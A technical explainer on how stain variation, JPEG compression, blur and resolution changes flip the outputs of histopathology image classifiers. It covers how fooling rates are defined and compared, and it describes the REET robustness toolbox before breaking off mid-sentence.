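# How stain, compression, blur and resolution changes flip the output of histopathology image classifiers

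## How a tissue slide becomes a digital image, and what can vary

Histopathology is the study of disease in thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and most cancer diagnoses depend on it. A doctor removes a piece of tissue, a laboratory mounts a coloured slice of it on glass, and a pathologist judges the shape and arrangement of the cells. Since the early 2000s, laboratories have been able to scan the whole slide into a digital file, which made it possible to use image classifiers. These programs, now almost always neural networks, take a picture of tissue and return a class such as "tumour" or "benign".

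Such a classifier can do very well on a test set but sometimes assigns the same tissue a different class when the stain is a little darker, the file is saved at a lower quality, the focus slips or the resolution changes. This change of class is called a flip, and the fooling rate is the share of tested images that flip. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, note that human eyesight compensates well for variation in staining, and they expect the effect on digital images to be larger.

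### From biopsy to glass slide

A prostate biopsy serves as the running example. In the routine described in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a technician fixes the tissue to prevent decay, removes the water, embeds the tissue in paraffin wax and cuts slices typically 4 to 5 micrometres thick (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre).

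A slice that thin is nearly transparent, so the technician dyes it. Haematoxylin attaches to nucleic acids and turns cell nuclei blue-purple. Eosin attaches to proteins and turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories worldwide use this pair of dyes, called H&E, on over 80% of the slides they stain, according to *An international study of stain variability in histopathology* (Dunn, Brettle and colleagues, 2025).

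Staining takes many chemical steps. In the manual protocol of the 2024 study, a slide goes through 25 baths and rinses before the coverslip goes on: xylene to dissolve the wax, ethanol in decreasing concentrations to rehydrate the tissue, haematoxylin, tap water, eosin, then ethanol and xylene again. Dunn and colleagues varied the time in the dye from 15 seconds to 6 minutes and found that light absorption rose almost linearly with time (correlation 0.99), so an extra minute in the dye makes a slide measurably darker.

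They also tracked three staining machines of the same model, with identical settings, through one working week. On each machine, absorption varied by 23 to 30% over the week (standard deviation as a share of the mean), against 6 to 9% within a single run. The variation in real tissue is probably smaller, because these figures come from a strip of test film, which gave noisier colour readings than liver tissue on the same slides in a separate comparison.

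Slides also differ between laboratories. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026) lists dye solutions that degrade with storage time and temperature, uneven section thickness, and the preferences of pathologists, some of whom like more haematoxylin and some more eosin. To isolate the effect of staining, *Staining normalization in histopathology* (2025) had 66 laboratories stain colon, kidney and skin tissue with routine H&E and held the other factors constant.

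### Scanner, file and datasets

A whole-slide scanner moves the glass under a microscope objective, refocuses as it goes and stitches the camera's pictures into one whole-slide image. Each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Clear glass gives values near 255 in all three. The image is often more than 100,000 pixels wide and high. Ten billion pixels at three bytes each would fill 30 gigabytes, so slide files normally use compression that discards some detail.

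CAMELYON is a public collection of 1,399 whole-slide images from five Dutch centres and three scanner models (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*). Each slide takes up about 2 gigabytes with JPEG compression. PatchCamelyon consists of 327,680 squares from the first CAMELYON release, each 96 × 96 pixels with a yes-or-no label for metastatic tumour (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*).

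### Patches, scores and the threshold

Ordinary image networks cannot process ten billion pixels at once, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into patches, small squares that the network classifies one at a time. The prostate cancer detector in Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, sorts patches of 300 × 300 pixels, about 150 µm across, into glandular tissue, non-glandular tissue and tumour.

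With two classes, the network computes a single score for each patch. The last layer produces a value z, which the function 1/(1 + e^−z) maps to the range from 0 to 1. If z is 0.08 for one patch of the biopsy, the score is 0.52, and with a threshold of 0.5 the patch counts as tumour. If a slightly darker stain then lowers z by 0.12, the score drops to 0.49 and the patch counts as benign. The same decrease in a patch with z = 3 leaves its score at about 0.95, so that patch still counts as tumour.

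Whether a patch flips depends on how far the image change moves its score and how close the score already was to the threshold. People choose the threshold. A laboratory that fears missed cancers might set it at 0.3, and then the patches most likely to flip are those scoring near 0.3. With three classes, the classifier usually picks the one with the highest score, so a flip means that another class now scores highest. A further step combines the patch results into a result for the whole slide. A large tumour covers many patches, so a few flips may not change the slide's result, but detecting a tiny metastasis may depend on one or two patches.

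### Stain: changing the dyes on paper

Researchers study flips systematically by writing each image change as a transformation, a function T(x; θ) that takes an image x and one or more parameters θ and returns an altered image of the same tissue. For stain, the parameters are the amounts or colours of the dyes.

Dyes absorb light by multiplication. If one layer lets half the red light through, two layers let a quarter through. A logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, and the result is the Beer-Lambert relation:

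OD = −log10(I / I0) = V × C

Here, I is the pixel's value in one colour channel, I0 is the value for clear glass (usually 255) and OD is the optical density. V is the stain matrix, which lists how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light. C is the amount of each dye at that pixel. Ruifrok and Johnston (2001), in *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution*, measured slides stained with a single dye to find the values in V. Scaled to unit length, the values for haematoxylin were 0.65 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.29 for blue, and those for eosin were 0.07, 0.99 and 0.11. Eosin looks pink because it absorbs almost only green light.

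A hypothetical pixel with exactly one unit of haematoxylin and no eosin has a red density of 0.65, so its red value is 255 × 10^−0.65, or about 57. With 10% more dye, the density rises to 0.715 and the red value falls to about 49. Green falls from 51 to 43 and blue from 131 to 122. Red loses 14% of its value and blue only about 6%, so the pixel changes in hue as well as in darkness. In a pale pixel with a red density of 0.065, the same 10% increase lowers the red value only from 220 to 216. Extra haematoxylin shows up mostly in the nuclei.

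A change in the dye's own colour changes V instead. With invented values of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.35 in the haematoxylin column, one unit of dye gives red, green and blue values of 64, 49 and 114, a redder purple. Some papers, including *Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the relation with the natural exponential. This multiplies every density by 2.303, which causes no problems unless someone mixes numbers from the two conventions.

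The snag is that V differs from slide to slide, and a finished H&E slide has no area with only one dye on it to measure conveniently. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, estimate it from the image itself:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and drop those below 0.15, which are nearly bare glass.
2. Find the flat plane through the origin that best fits the remaining points in red-green-blue density space. (The tool is singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which data vary most.)
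3. Project the points onto the plane and compute the angle of each.
4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles. These two directions are the dyes.

The last step works because no pixel can hold a negative amount of dye. Every pixel is therefore a mixture that lies between the two pure dyes, so the pure dyes are at the edges of the cloud. The method uses percentiles instead of the true extremes so that a few noisy pixels don't distort the result.

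Once V is known, software solves the relation for C, scales each dye's values in C so that their 99th percentile matches that of a reference image, multiplies the result by the reference's stain matrix and converts it back to colour values. Laboratories use this procedure, called stain transfer, to make slides look alike, which is known as stain normalisation. Stress tests use the same procedure to introduce stain differences between slides.

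Estimating stain colours from the image can be unreliable. Macenko and colleagues report inconsistent results when a slide carries three or more dyes. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, pooled ten sample areas per slide but still had to adjust the filter by hand where the colour of blood or other artefacts distorted the estimate. The estimate should be even less reliable for a single patch with hardly any nuclei, since the patch has no pure haematoxylin edge. Landini, Martinelli and Piccinini (2020), describing their stain separation plugin *Colour Deconvolution 2*, advise against using JPEG files as input, which rules out many slide archives.

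### JPEG: what the quality setting discards

JPEG compression starts by converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Human eyes resolve colour less sharply than brightness, so many encoders keep only one colour value for every 2 × 2 group of pixels. This makes the colours bleed slightly into each other at the border between a blue nucleus and pink cytoplasm.

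The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from flat to very fine. The amounts of the 64 patterns, called coefficients, fully describe the block. The main loss occurs during quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns generally get larger steps than coarse ones, so their coefficients round to zero first.

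The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales the steps. In libjpeg, a widely used encoder, one mid-frequency pattern has a step of 16 at quality 80 and 133 at quality 15. A coefficient of 50 is decoded as 48 at quality 80 and as 0 at quality 15, which removes the pattern from that block. In tissue images, the fine grain inside the nuclei fades early as quality drops. At very low quality, the edges of the blocks become visible as an artificial grid.

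Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues report that many scanner systems use a JPEG quality of 80 or its equivalent as standard, while Dunn and colleagues scanned their liver sections at 70. The prostate study uses the phrase "80% compression", but this evidently refers to quality, since its detector does worse as the number falls. Scanner makers scale their quality settings differently, so 80 on one scanner need not equal 80 on another. Even at quality 100, rounding loses a little information. A scanned slide has usually been compressed already, so a test that saves it at quality 40 compresses it a second time.

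### Focus: Gaussian blur and the real thing

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The kernel size is a separate setting that gives the side length of the square window of pixels included in the average.

People confuse the kernel size of a Gaussian blur with its width, σ, but both affect the result. In a 5 × 5 kernel with σ = 0.5, the central pixel keeps about 62% of the weight and the image hardly changes. With σ = 5, it keeps about 4%, and the result is nearly a plain average of the 25 pixels. A 1 × 1 kernel changes nothing, whatever the width. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues give the kernel sizes for their blur levels, in steps of 2 pixels, but not the widths. They may have let OpenCV, the image library they used, derive the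 width from the kernel size, but anyone repeating the test has to guess the width. Pixel size also matters, because σ = 2 pixels corresponds to 0.5 µm of tissue in a fine scan and 1 µm in a coarser one.

Gaussian blur only approximates real defocus. An out-of-focus point of light spreads into something closer to a disc than a bell curve. The tissue section has depth, so one layer of nuclei can be sharp while another is blurred. Autofocus may also fail in one region and work in the next. Real defocus occurs before the camera adds noise and before compression, whereas a simulation smooths pixels after both steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues separate defocus from motion blur, which occurs when the slide moves during the exposure and smears the image in one direction.

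### Resolution: micrometres per pixel

Pathologists describe magnification as ×20 or ×40, after the objective lens. As a rule of thumb, ×40 means about 0.25 µm of tissue per pixel and ×20 about 0.5 µm, but pixel size depends on the camera as much as the lens. In the first CAMELYON release, one hospital scanned with a ×20 objective and got pixels of 0.24 µm, while the other used ×40 and got 0.23 µm, according to *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*.

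Scans with the same magnification label can also differ in pixel size. Three scanners in the prostate study, all nominally at ×40, produced images at 0.231, 0.264 and 0.275 µm per pixel. Halving the width and height of each scan to get "×20" would make a patch 300 pixels wide cover 139 µm of tissue on one machine and 165 µm on another, and the same nucleus would span 19% more pixels in the finer scan. The study avoids this by setting the scale in micrometres.

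Resampling computes a new pixel grid from an old one. Shrinking an image by half averages each 2 × 2 group of pixels into one. If every row has the values 60, 200, 60, 200, each row of the smaller image becomes 130, 130. Enlarging it again gives 130 four times, which restores the size but not the stripes. In general, pixels of 0.5 µm cannot represent a repeating pattern finer than 1 µm. Keeping every second pixel without averaging is worse, because it turns fine texture into false coarse texture. Zhang, Sun and colleagues give the typical practical case, a classifier trained at ×40 that later receives ×20 slides enlarged to fit.

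### Where each change arises and who can set it

| Change | Where it arises | Transform parameter | What a user can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain | Laboratory; the scanner then shifts the colours further | Amount of each dye, or the stain matrix | Dye batch, bath times, section thickness; after scanning, only digital correction |
| JPEG | File | Quality, 1 to 100 | Scanner's export setting and every later save |
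| Focus | Scanner, sometimes with help from thick or folded tissue | Blur width | Focus settings, or a new scan |
| Resolution | Scanner, or software that resizes | Micrometres per pixel | Objective and scanner; the resizing before classification |

A laboratory that still has the glass slide can rescan it if the image is blurred, which is why the CAMELYON team had every scan inspected by eye. A hospital or researcher with only the image files can adjust the colours and resize the images, but cannot recover detail lost to blur or compression.

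Stain is the hardest change to trace to a single step, because both staining and scanning affect colour. Schoenpflug and colleagues analysed a dataset in which the same tissues went through 13 staining conditions and seven scanners. Haematoxylin strength varied more between staining conditions than between scanners (standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.47). The angle between the two dyes' colours, which measures how easily blue can be told from pink, varied more between scanners (3.7 degrees) than between staining conditions (1.9 degrees). The paper attributes variation in eosin strength to the scanner, but its printed figures are slightly higher for staining conditions (0.28) than for scanners (0.25). A new scanner can therefore change the colours of a laboratory's slide images even if its dyes stay the same.

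## What a fooling rate counts and when two rates can be compared

The term "fooling rate" comes from work on attacks against classifiers of everyday photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern of pixel noise that would change a network's answer on almost any photograph. They built it from 10,000 images in ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. Their algorithm went through the images one by one, computed the smallest extra change that would push each into another class, and added that change to the pattern. No pixel value could move by more than 10 of its 255 levels. The finished pattern changed the predicted class of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on the network.

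The paper, presented at a computer vision conference in 2017, calls this share the fooling rate or fooling ratio. It is the number of images whose prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was right, divided by the total number of images. Pathology researchers later adopted the term. *REET* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2022) uses it for changes in stain, compression, focus and resolution but gives no formula. Other papers use similar names for different counts, so two published rates can differ even if the classifiers behave identically.

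### Four numbers from one experiment

Let f(x) be the class that a classifier predicts for image x, y the correct class and N the number of images. T(x; θ) is the transformed image, as before. The fooling rate over all images is

FR_all = (number of images with f(T(x; θ)) ≠ f(x)) / N

Nobody needs to know the correct class to compute this, so a laboratory can measure it on its own slides without asking a pathologist to label them. The rate over correctly classified images does need labels:

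FR_correct = (number of images with f(x) = y and f(T(x; θ)) ≠ y) / (number of images with f(x) = y)

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 patches and two classes, tumour and benign, a classifier gets 920 patches right and 80 wrong. A slightly darker stain then makes 70 of the right answers wrong and 20 of the wrong answers right.

| Measure | Images counted | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
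| Fooling rate over all images | 70 + 20 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Fooling rate over correct images | 70 | 920 | 7.6% |
| Share wrong after the change | 70 + 60 | 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Fall in accuracy | 70 − 20 | 1,000 | 5.0 points |

Accuracy falls least because the 20 corrected answers cancel 20 of the new errors. If the stain had corrected 70 answers and made 70 others wrong, accuracy would have stayed at 92% while 14% of the patches flipped. Readers therefore can't work out the fooling rate from a paper that reports only accuracy. A fall from 92% to 87% fits any rate from 5% (no wrong answers corrected) to 21% (all 80 wrong answers corrected and 130 right ones made wrong).

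In the example, a quarter of the wrong answers flip but only 7.6% of the right ones do. A real classifier would probably show a gap in the same direction, because patches that score near the threshold are easier both to misclassify and to flip. With three or more classes, a patch can also move from one wrong class to another, which counts as a flip but doesn't change accuracy.

The fooling rate over correctly classified images can also mislead when used to compare two classifiers. If classifier A gets 920 patches right and classifier B gets 800, B's denominator probably contains fewer hard patches, which makes B look steadier than it is. Computing both rates on the patches that both classifiers get right fixes this.

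Security researchers usually use the term "attack success rate". *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) both define it over correctly classified images, which gives 7.6% in the example. The 2026 paper explicitly does this to separate the attack's effect from errors the classifier makes anyway. It also defines an "adversarial accuracy", which applies the attack only to correctly classified images. In the example, this would be 850 of 1,000, or 85.0%, compared with an accuracy of 87.0% when all 1,000 patches are darkened.

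Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use the same term for the share of images classified wrongly after the change, the 13.0% in the table. They attacked seven networks with pixel noise on four medical datasets, including PathMNIST, a set of tissue patches in nine classes. The networks had learned from ImageNet photographs, and the researchers did not retrain them on medical images. The success rates barely changed when the noise became 16 times stronger. For one family of networks, attacked with full access to their internals, the rates stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. A network that never learned the nine tissue classes probably gets most patches wrong before any attack, and this definition counts those errors as successes. That is a simpler explanation for the steady rates than the paper's conclusion that attack success has little to do with how strong or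 visible the noise is.

The destruction rate measures the reverse of fooling. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, started from photographs that a network classified correctly until pixel noise made it wrong. They then applied a second change, such as blur, JPEG compression or printing the picture and photographing the print, and counted how many answers became right again:

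d = (right when clean, wrong with noise, right after the second change) / (right when clean, wrong with noise)

If saving the 70 newly wrong patches as JPEG files made the classifier label 28 of them correctly again, the destruction rate would be 40%. A high destruction rate means that the noise is fragile, not that the fooling rate is high.

Kurakin and colleagues also showed how much the choice of images matters. With one attack method, printing and photographing undid 40.4% of the errors among randomly chosen images but 60.0% among images the network had misclassified with high confidence. With another method, the rate was 12.5% for the random images and 5.1% for the selected ones. Each batch had only 102 images, so the exact values are imprecise, but a test set of selected images clearly can't replace a random one.

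### One setting for every image, or the worst for each

The rates in the table are fixed-setting rates, because every patch got the same θ. This matches a laboratory that changes its export quality from 80 to 70 and wants to know what will happen. The worst-case rate allows a whole range of settings, Θ, and counts an image if any of them flips it:

FR_worst = (number of images for which some θ in Θ gives f(T(x; θ)) ≠ f(x)) / N

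The worst-case rate is at least as high as the fixed-setting rate for every θ in the range, and it can be far higher. Suppose JPEG quality 80 flips only the first patch in a test, quality 79 only the second, and so on through 20 patches and 20 settings. Each fixed-setting rate is 5%, but the worst-case rate is 100%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library for testing attacks, uses this argument against tables that list one error rate per attack. With n images and n attacks, every rate in such a table can be near zero even if an attacker could fool the classifier on every image.

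Separate rates for stain, JPEG, blur and resolution changes don't determine the share of patches that at least one of them flips. If each of the four flips 9% of the patches, that share can be anywhere from 9%, if they all flip the same patches, to 36%, if no two flip the same patch. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image before averaging across images.

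If a search finds a setting that flips the classifier's output, the image belongs in the count, but the search can miss such settings because it cannot try every value of a continuous parameter. Every published worst-case rate over a continuous range is therefore a lower bound, and it depends on the search budget, meaning the number of settings or optimisation steps tried per image.

If one random stain setting flips a patch with probability 5% and the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 draws flips it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With the same classifier, it would be 23% for 5 draws and over 99% for 100.

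Real draws aren't independent, because they are all applied to the same patch. A patch with z = 3 in the score formula may keep its class under every permitted stain, while one with z = 0.08 may flip half the time. If 10% of the patches are of the second kind and the rest are of the first, one draw per patch still gives a fooling rate of 5%, but 20 draws per patch give only 10%, since the other 90% never flip. A 5% rate from one draw per patch could therefore mean that a few borderline patches flip often or that any patch might flip occasionally.

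*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured this on small photographs in ten classes, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 3 pixels. One network was right on 92.6% of the unaltered images and 60.9% after one random change per image. With the worst of ten random changes per image, accuracy was 20.1%. If each change had fooled the network independently of the others, accuracy would have fallen below 1% (0.609 to the tenth power), so the damage was concentrated in some images. Trying all 775 settings on a grid lowered accuracy to 2.8%, so the ten random changes had missed many images on which the network could be fooled.

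The type of search mattered as much as its length. Engstrom and colleagues also ran 200 steps of gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the angle and shift in whichever direction increases the network's error. Accuracy was then 62.7%, slightly higher than after a single random draw. The error has many small local peaks as the angle and shift vary, and gradient search gets stuck on one of them. The angles that fooled a network also did not form one continuous range, so testing only the two ends of a range can miss flips in the middle.

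Repeating part of a grid search with a finer grid is a simple way to check whether the original grid was fine enough. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) did this with 7,500 settings and found only slightly lower accuracy, which suggests that the coarser grid was adequate. If the fooling rate is still rising when the search ends, the true worst-case rate is higher than the measured one.

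Worst-case fooling rates are hard to compare when the image changes have different numbers of parameters. JPEG quality has 100 possible values, so a computer can try all of them and get the exact worst-case rate for that encoder. A stain change with four adjustable numbers and 20 values for each has 160,000 combinations per patch, and a search that tries only some of them gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Comparing the two rates then means comparing an exact figure with a lower bound. The stain change also has more opportunities to flip the classifier's output, because it can vary four numbers together instead of one.

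### How much blur equals how much stain?

If a classifier has a fooling rate of 9% under a stain change and 4% under blur, it may or may not be more sensitive to stain, because each rate depends on how much stain or blur the test applied. There is no natural way to compare the size of a 10% increase in haematoxylin with that of a blur 1 µm wide.

Two blurs with the same width in pixels may not be equally strong. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested classifiers on cell images of 40 × 40 pixels and blurred them either before or after shrinking them to that size. If the original is 160 pixels wide, a blur width of 1.6 pixels before shrinking corresponds to 0.4 pixels afterwards, so the researchers rescaled the widths before comparing them. For tissue images, micrometres are the safest unit for blur width.

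Between different types of change, researchers have four main ways to match strengths, and each has a weakness.

The most practical way to compare two kinds of change is to test each over the range that laboratories produce. A test might use JPEG qualities from 70 to 80, since both occur as scanner settings, and dye amounts within the range that staining machines show over a week. The result then shows which change flips more outputs under ordinary conditions. But such ranges come from a handful of laboratories and machines, and they leave out how often each change occurs. Blur that flips the output for 20% of the patches on one slide in fifty affects 0.4% of all patches, while a compression setting that flips 2% on every slide affects five times as many.

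Another way is to ask how much change people can tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed pictures to about 2,000 online participants for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. They tested eight kinds of change, including blur, JPEG compression and colour shifts, and for each found the strength at which participants' answers became significantly worse, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to nearly 1. A network should then be at least as steady as people are up to that strength.

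This standard is appealing for medicine, where the classifier takes over part of a human task, but the limits vary with the images and with how human performance is measured. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on one photo collection and 0.60 on another with much smaller pictures. For contrast, it was 0.77 if people only had to keep their accuracy, but 0.28 if they had to stick to their answer for the original. Hu and colleagues say that the limits hold only for one kind of image. Pathologists would need a separate experiment for each diagnostic task, and their time is expensive. A visible change also isn't necessarily harmful, since a pathologist may notice at once that a slide is pinker and still read it without difficulty.

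**Distance between images** can be measured with little computation and no volunteers. Mean squared error averages the squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, so it comes somewhat closer to human perception. Neither measure accounts for which pixels matter. If every pixel in a patch darkens by 8 levels, the mean squared error is 64. It is also 64 if 1% of the pixels change by 80 levels and the rest stay the same, but the second change might have erased the only two suspicious nuclei. Engstrom and colleagues similarly note that rotation hardly changes how a picture looks but can change nearly every pixel value.

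Distance in a network's internal features isn't a neutral scale either. *HistoFID* (2026) compared six encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and scaled each one's response so that the image change that disrupted it most scored 1. For Inception-v3, an older network trained on photographs, blur scored 0.42 and JPEG at quality 30 scored 0.25. For the pathology model Phikon-v2, blur scored 0.03 and JPEG 0.69. A blur test and a JPEG test matched on Inception-v3 distances would therefore be badly mismatched on Phikon-v2 distances.

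The last option is to adjust each change until it causes **the same loss of accuracy**. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, tuned six natural changes and one kind of pixel noise until each lowered a standard network's accuracy by 10 points. They then used these strengths to compare training methods, which is sensible. But the method can't show whether a classifier is more sensitive to stain or blur, because it sets the two losses equal by design. The strengths also depend on the network used for tuning. The paper's matching formula counts changed predictions over all images, while its results report the fall in accuracy. These measures differ (9.0% and 5.0 points in the invented example), so anyone repeating the work has to choose one.

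For a laboratory, the observed range seems the best of the four, despite its gaps, because it is the only one tied to changes the laboratory will encounter. Publishing the fooling rate across the whole range instead of at one point also helps, because a reader who thinks the range is too wide can look up the rate for a narrower one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* does this for attack strength.

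### Flips without any change, and the direction of the rest

A test can also change the image in unintended ways. Software that darkens a stain, for example, rounds every recomputed colour value, and a patch whose score is near the threshold may flip from the rounding alone. Every test therefore needs a control that runs the same software with a neutral setting, such as multiplying dye amounts by 1, using a 1 × 1 blur kernel, or resampling the image to its existing pixel size. For JPEG, the natural control is a lossless save.

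Suppose the neutral stain setting flips 2% of the patches and the darker stain flips 9%. The 7-point difference only roughly estimates the stain's own effect, because some borderline patches may flip in the control but not under the darker stain, so it is better to report both rates. Kurakin and colleagues included such a control when they printed and photographed untouched images alongside the attacked ones. In one batch, printing and photographing alone lowered accuracy on the untouched images from 85.3% to 79.8%. Hu and colleagues likewise compare a network's consistency with its consistency on the least altered images, rather than with 100%.

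A single rate also doesn't show the direction of the flips. The 90 flips in the invented example might consist of 80 from tumour to benign and 10 from benign to tumour. Of the 80, 65 could be tumours that the classifier now misses and 15 could be false alarms that it no longer raises. If the directions were swapped, the fooling rate would still be 9.0%, but the main problem would be false alarms. Flips may well favour one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their noise pattern pushed most photographs into a few dominant classes.

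Flips that go mostly in one direction are a useful clue to the cause. If the darker stain lowers nearly every score, most flips go from tumour to benign, and a lower threshold for such slides could undo many of them. If similar numbers flip each way, changing the threshold will not help much.

The threshold affects both which patches flip and how many. If the stain lowers every z by 0.12, patches with z between 0 and 0.12 flip at a threshold of 0.5, and patches with z between about −0.85 and −0.73 flip at a threshold of 0.3. If 90 of 1,000 patches are in the first band and 30 are in the second, the fooling rate drops from 9% to 3%, even though the stain shifts every z by the same amount. A fair comparison of two classifiers requires setting both thresholds by the same rule, for instance so that each classifier finds 95% of the tumour patches in the unaltered images.

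Some papers avoid the threshold by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random tumour patch scores higher than a random benign one. The AUC can't replace a fooling rate, because if every z falls by 0.12, the order of the patches and the AUC stay the same, but patches near the threshold still flip. *FOSSIL* (2025), a study of skin images for diagnosing mpox, reports a case that looks similar. Under JPEG compression, blur and changes in brightness or contrast, its baseline network kept a high AUC but was less accurate than the network trained with the new method. The paper attributes this to overfitting and poor calibration, meaning scores that don't match the true probabilities.

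Fooling rates are also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. A two-class classifier that answered at random, calling half the images tumour, would flip on 50% of images. With 1,000 equally likely classes, it would flip on 99.9%. The rates of around 80 or 90% on ImageNet therefore don't indicate what rate to expect from a tumour detector. A classifier that calls every image benign has a fooling rate of zero, so a fooling rate means little without the classifier's accuracy.

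### A thousand patches from twenty slides

If 90 of 1,000 independent patches flip, the usual 95% interval for the fooling rate runs from about 7.2% to 10.8%. But patches from one slide share the same dye bath, scanner run and patient, and tend to flip together.

Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patches per slide and ρ is the correlation between patches from the same slide. With 20 slides, 50 patches from each and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. The 1,000 patches carry about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 3% to 15%. A second classifier with a fooling rate of 6% on another set of slides may be no more robust than the first.

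Researchers can get a more realistic confidence interval for a fooling rate by resampling whole slides, or whole patients if some have several slides, and recomputing the rate each time. Cutting more patches from the same 20 slides barely narrows this interval. To find out whether stain or blur flips the classifier's output on more patches, researchers should test both on the same slides and compare the two rates within each slide, which removes much of the variation between patients.

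### When the evidence is gone

All of these rates rest on the assumption that the altered image still shows what the original showed. That is usually safe for a modest change in stain, but less so for blur or lost resolution. Suppose a patch contains a small tumour that a pathologist can recognise only by the coarse grain inside its nuclei. At 2 µm per pixel, a nucleus 8 µm wide spans four pixels and the grain is no longer visible. If the classifier's output changes to "benign", the patch counts as a flip, but it is unclear whether the new output is an error, because the image no longer shows the feature that identified the tumour.

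When an image is so degraded that nobody could make the diagnosis from it, a flip from tumour to normal is still an error for the patient, because the tumour is there and the report would miss it. But the flip is much weaker evidence that the classifier is unstable. The right output would have been "unreadable", which a two-class model cannot give. Such a flip should therefore count in a test of the whole diagnostic system, but not in a test of how well the classifier uses the available evidence.

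Researchers can separate the classifier's real failures from flips on unreadable patches by having pathologists read the altered patches without seeing the originals and letting them answer "cannot tell". Suppose strong blur flips the classifier's output on 90 of 1,000 patches, and the pathologists can no longer read 200 of the 1,000. If 30 of the flips are on unreadable patches, the other 60 are real failures, a rate of 7.5% on the 800 readable patches. The pathologists should also read some unaltered patches twice, because they don't always give the same answer both times.

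The acceptable amount of blur depends on the diagnosis. The car experiment allowed defocus blur up to 0.98 on the scale of visual loss, presumably because a car's outline stays visible even under heavy blur. Heavy blur may also leave the shape of a gland visible, but it will hide the texture of a nucleus. Kurakin and colleagues had a similar problem with pixel noise, which at high strength made photographs unrecognisable even to people, and they capped the strength in their later experiments.

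One objection to this procedure is that pathologists may not be the right judges of what information is left. A light Gaussian blur weakens fine detail without deleting it. Software can partly restore that detail, so a network might still use it even when a person can't see it. A flip on a patch that pathologists call unreadable could then be a real failure. The objection is weaker for lost resolution, since shrinking an image can erase a fine pattern completely.

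The classifier may have kept its answer on the 170 unreadable patches that did not flip because it relies on overall colour, or on nothing in the image at all, so an unchanged answer does not by itself show stability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, tested models that answer multiple-choice and other written questions about tissue images. On one question, Patho-R1-7B picked the same correct option when it got the right image, an unrelated image, a blank image or no image, so its fooling rate on that question would be zero under any blur. Across five question sets, it averaged 55.4% with images and 43.8% without. An ordinary patch classifier has no question text to guess from, but it can have a default class, and feeding it blank patches is a quick way to find out which.

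## REET: searching for image changes that flip a prediction

The Robustness Evaluation and Enhancement Toolbox (REET) is a Python library that searches for slight changes in stain, compression, focus or resolution that change a tissue classifier's prediction. It can also train a classifier to withstand the changes it finds. Alex Foote, Amina Asif, Nasir Rajpoot and Fayyaz Minhas of the University of Warwick published it in the journal *Bioinformatics* in 2022. They describe it as the first such toolbox specifically for pathology, though similar ones already existed for attacking photograph classifiers.

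### Inputs, transformations and outputs

The user gives REET a trained network and test images, then picks a transformation. The choices are stain, compression, focus and blur, resolution, brightness, geometric changes such as rotation, and pixel noise. REET reports the change in accuracy and the fooling rate, and shows the altered images so the user can check whether the tissue is still readable. Users can add their own transformations and measures. According to the survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), REET also works with segmentation models, which outline structures in the tissue instead of naming a class.

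REET searches for a harmful setting for each image separately, so its fooling rates are worst-case. The three-page article gives neither the allowed range of settings nor the search budget, and refers readers to the code repository and a supplement for details.

### The optimisation problem

Two of REET's authors wrote the problem out in a later benchmark (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*). With θ for the transform parameters, as before, it is

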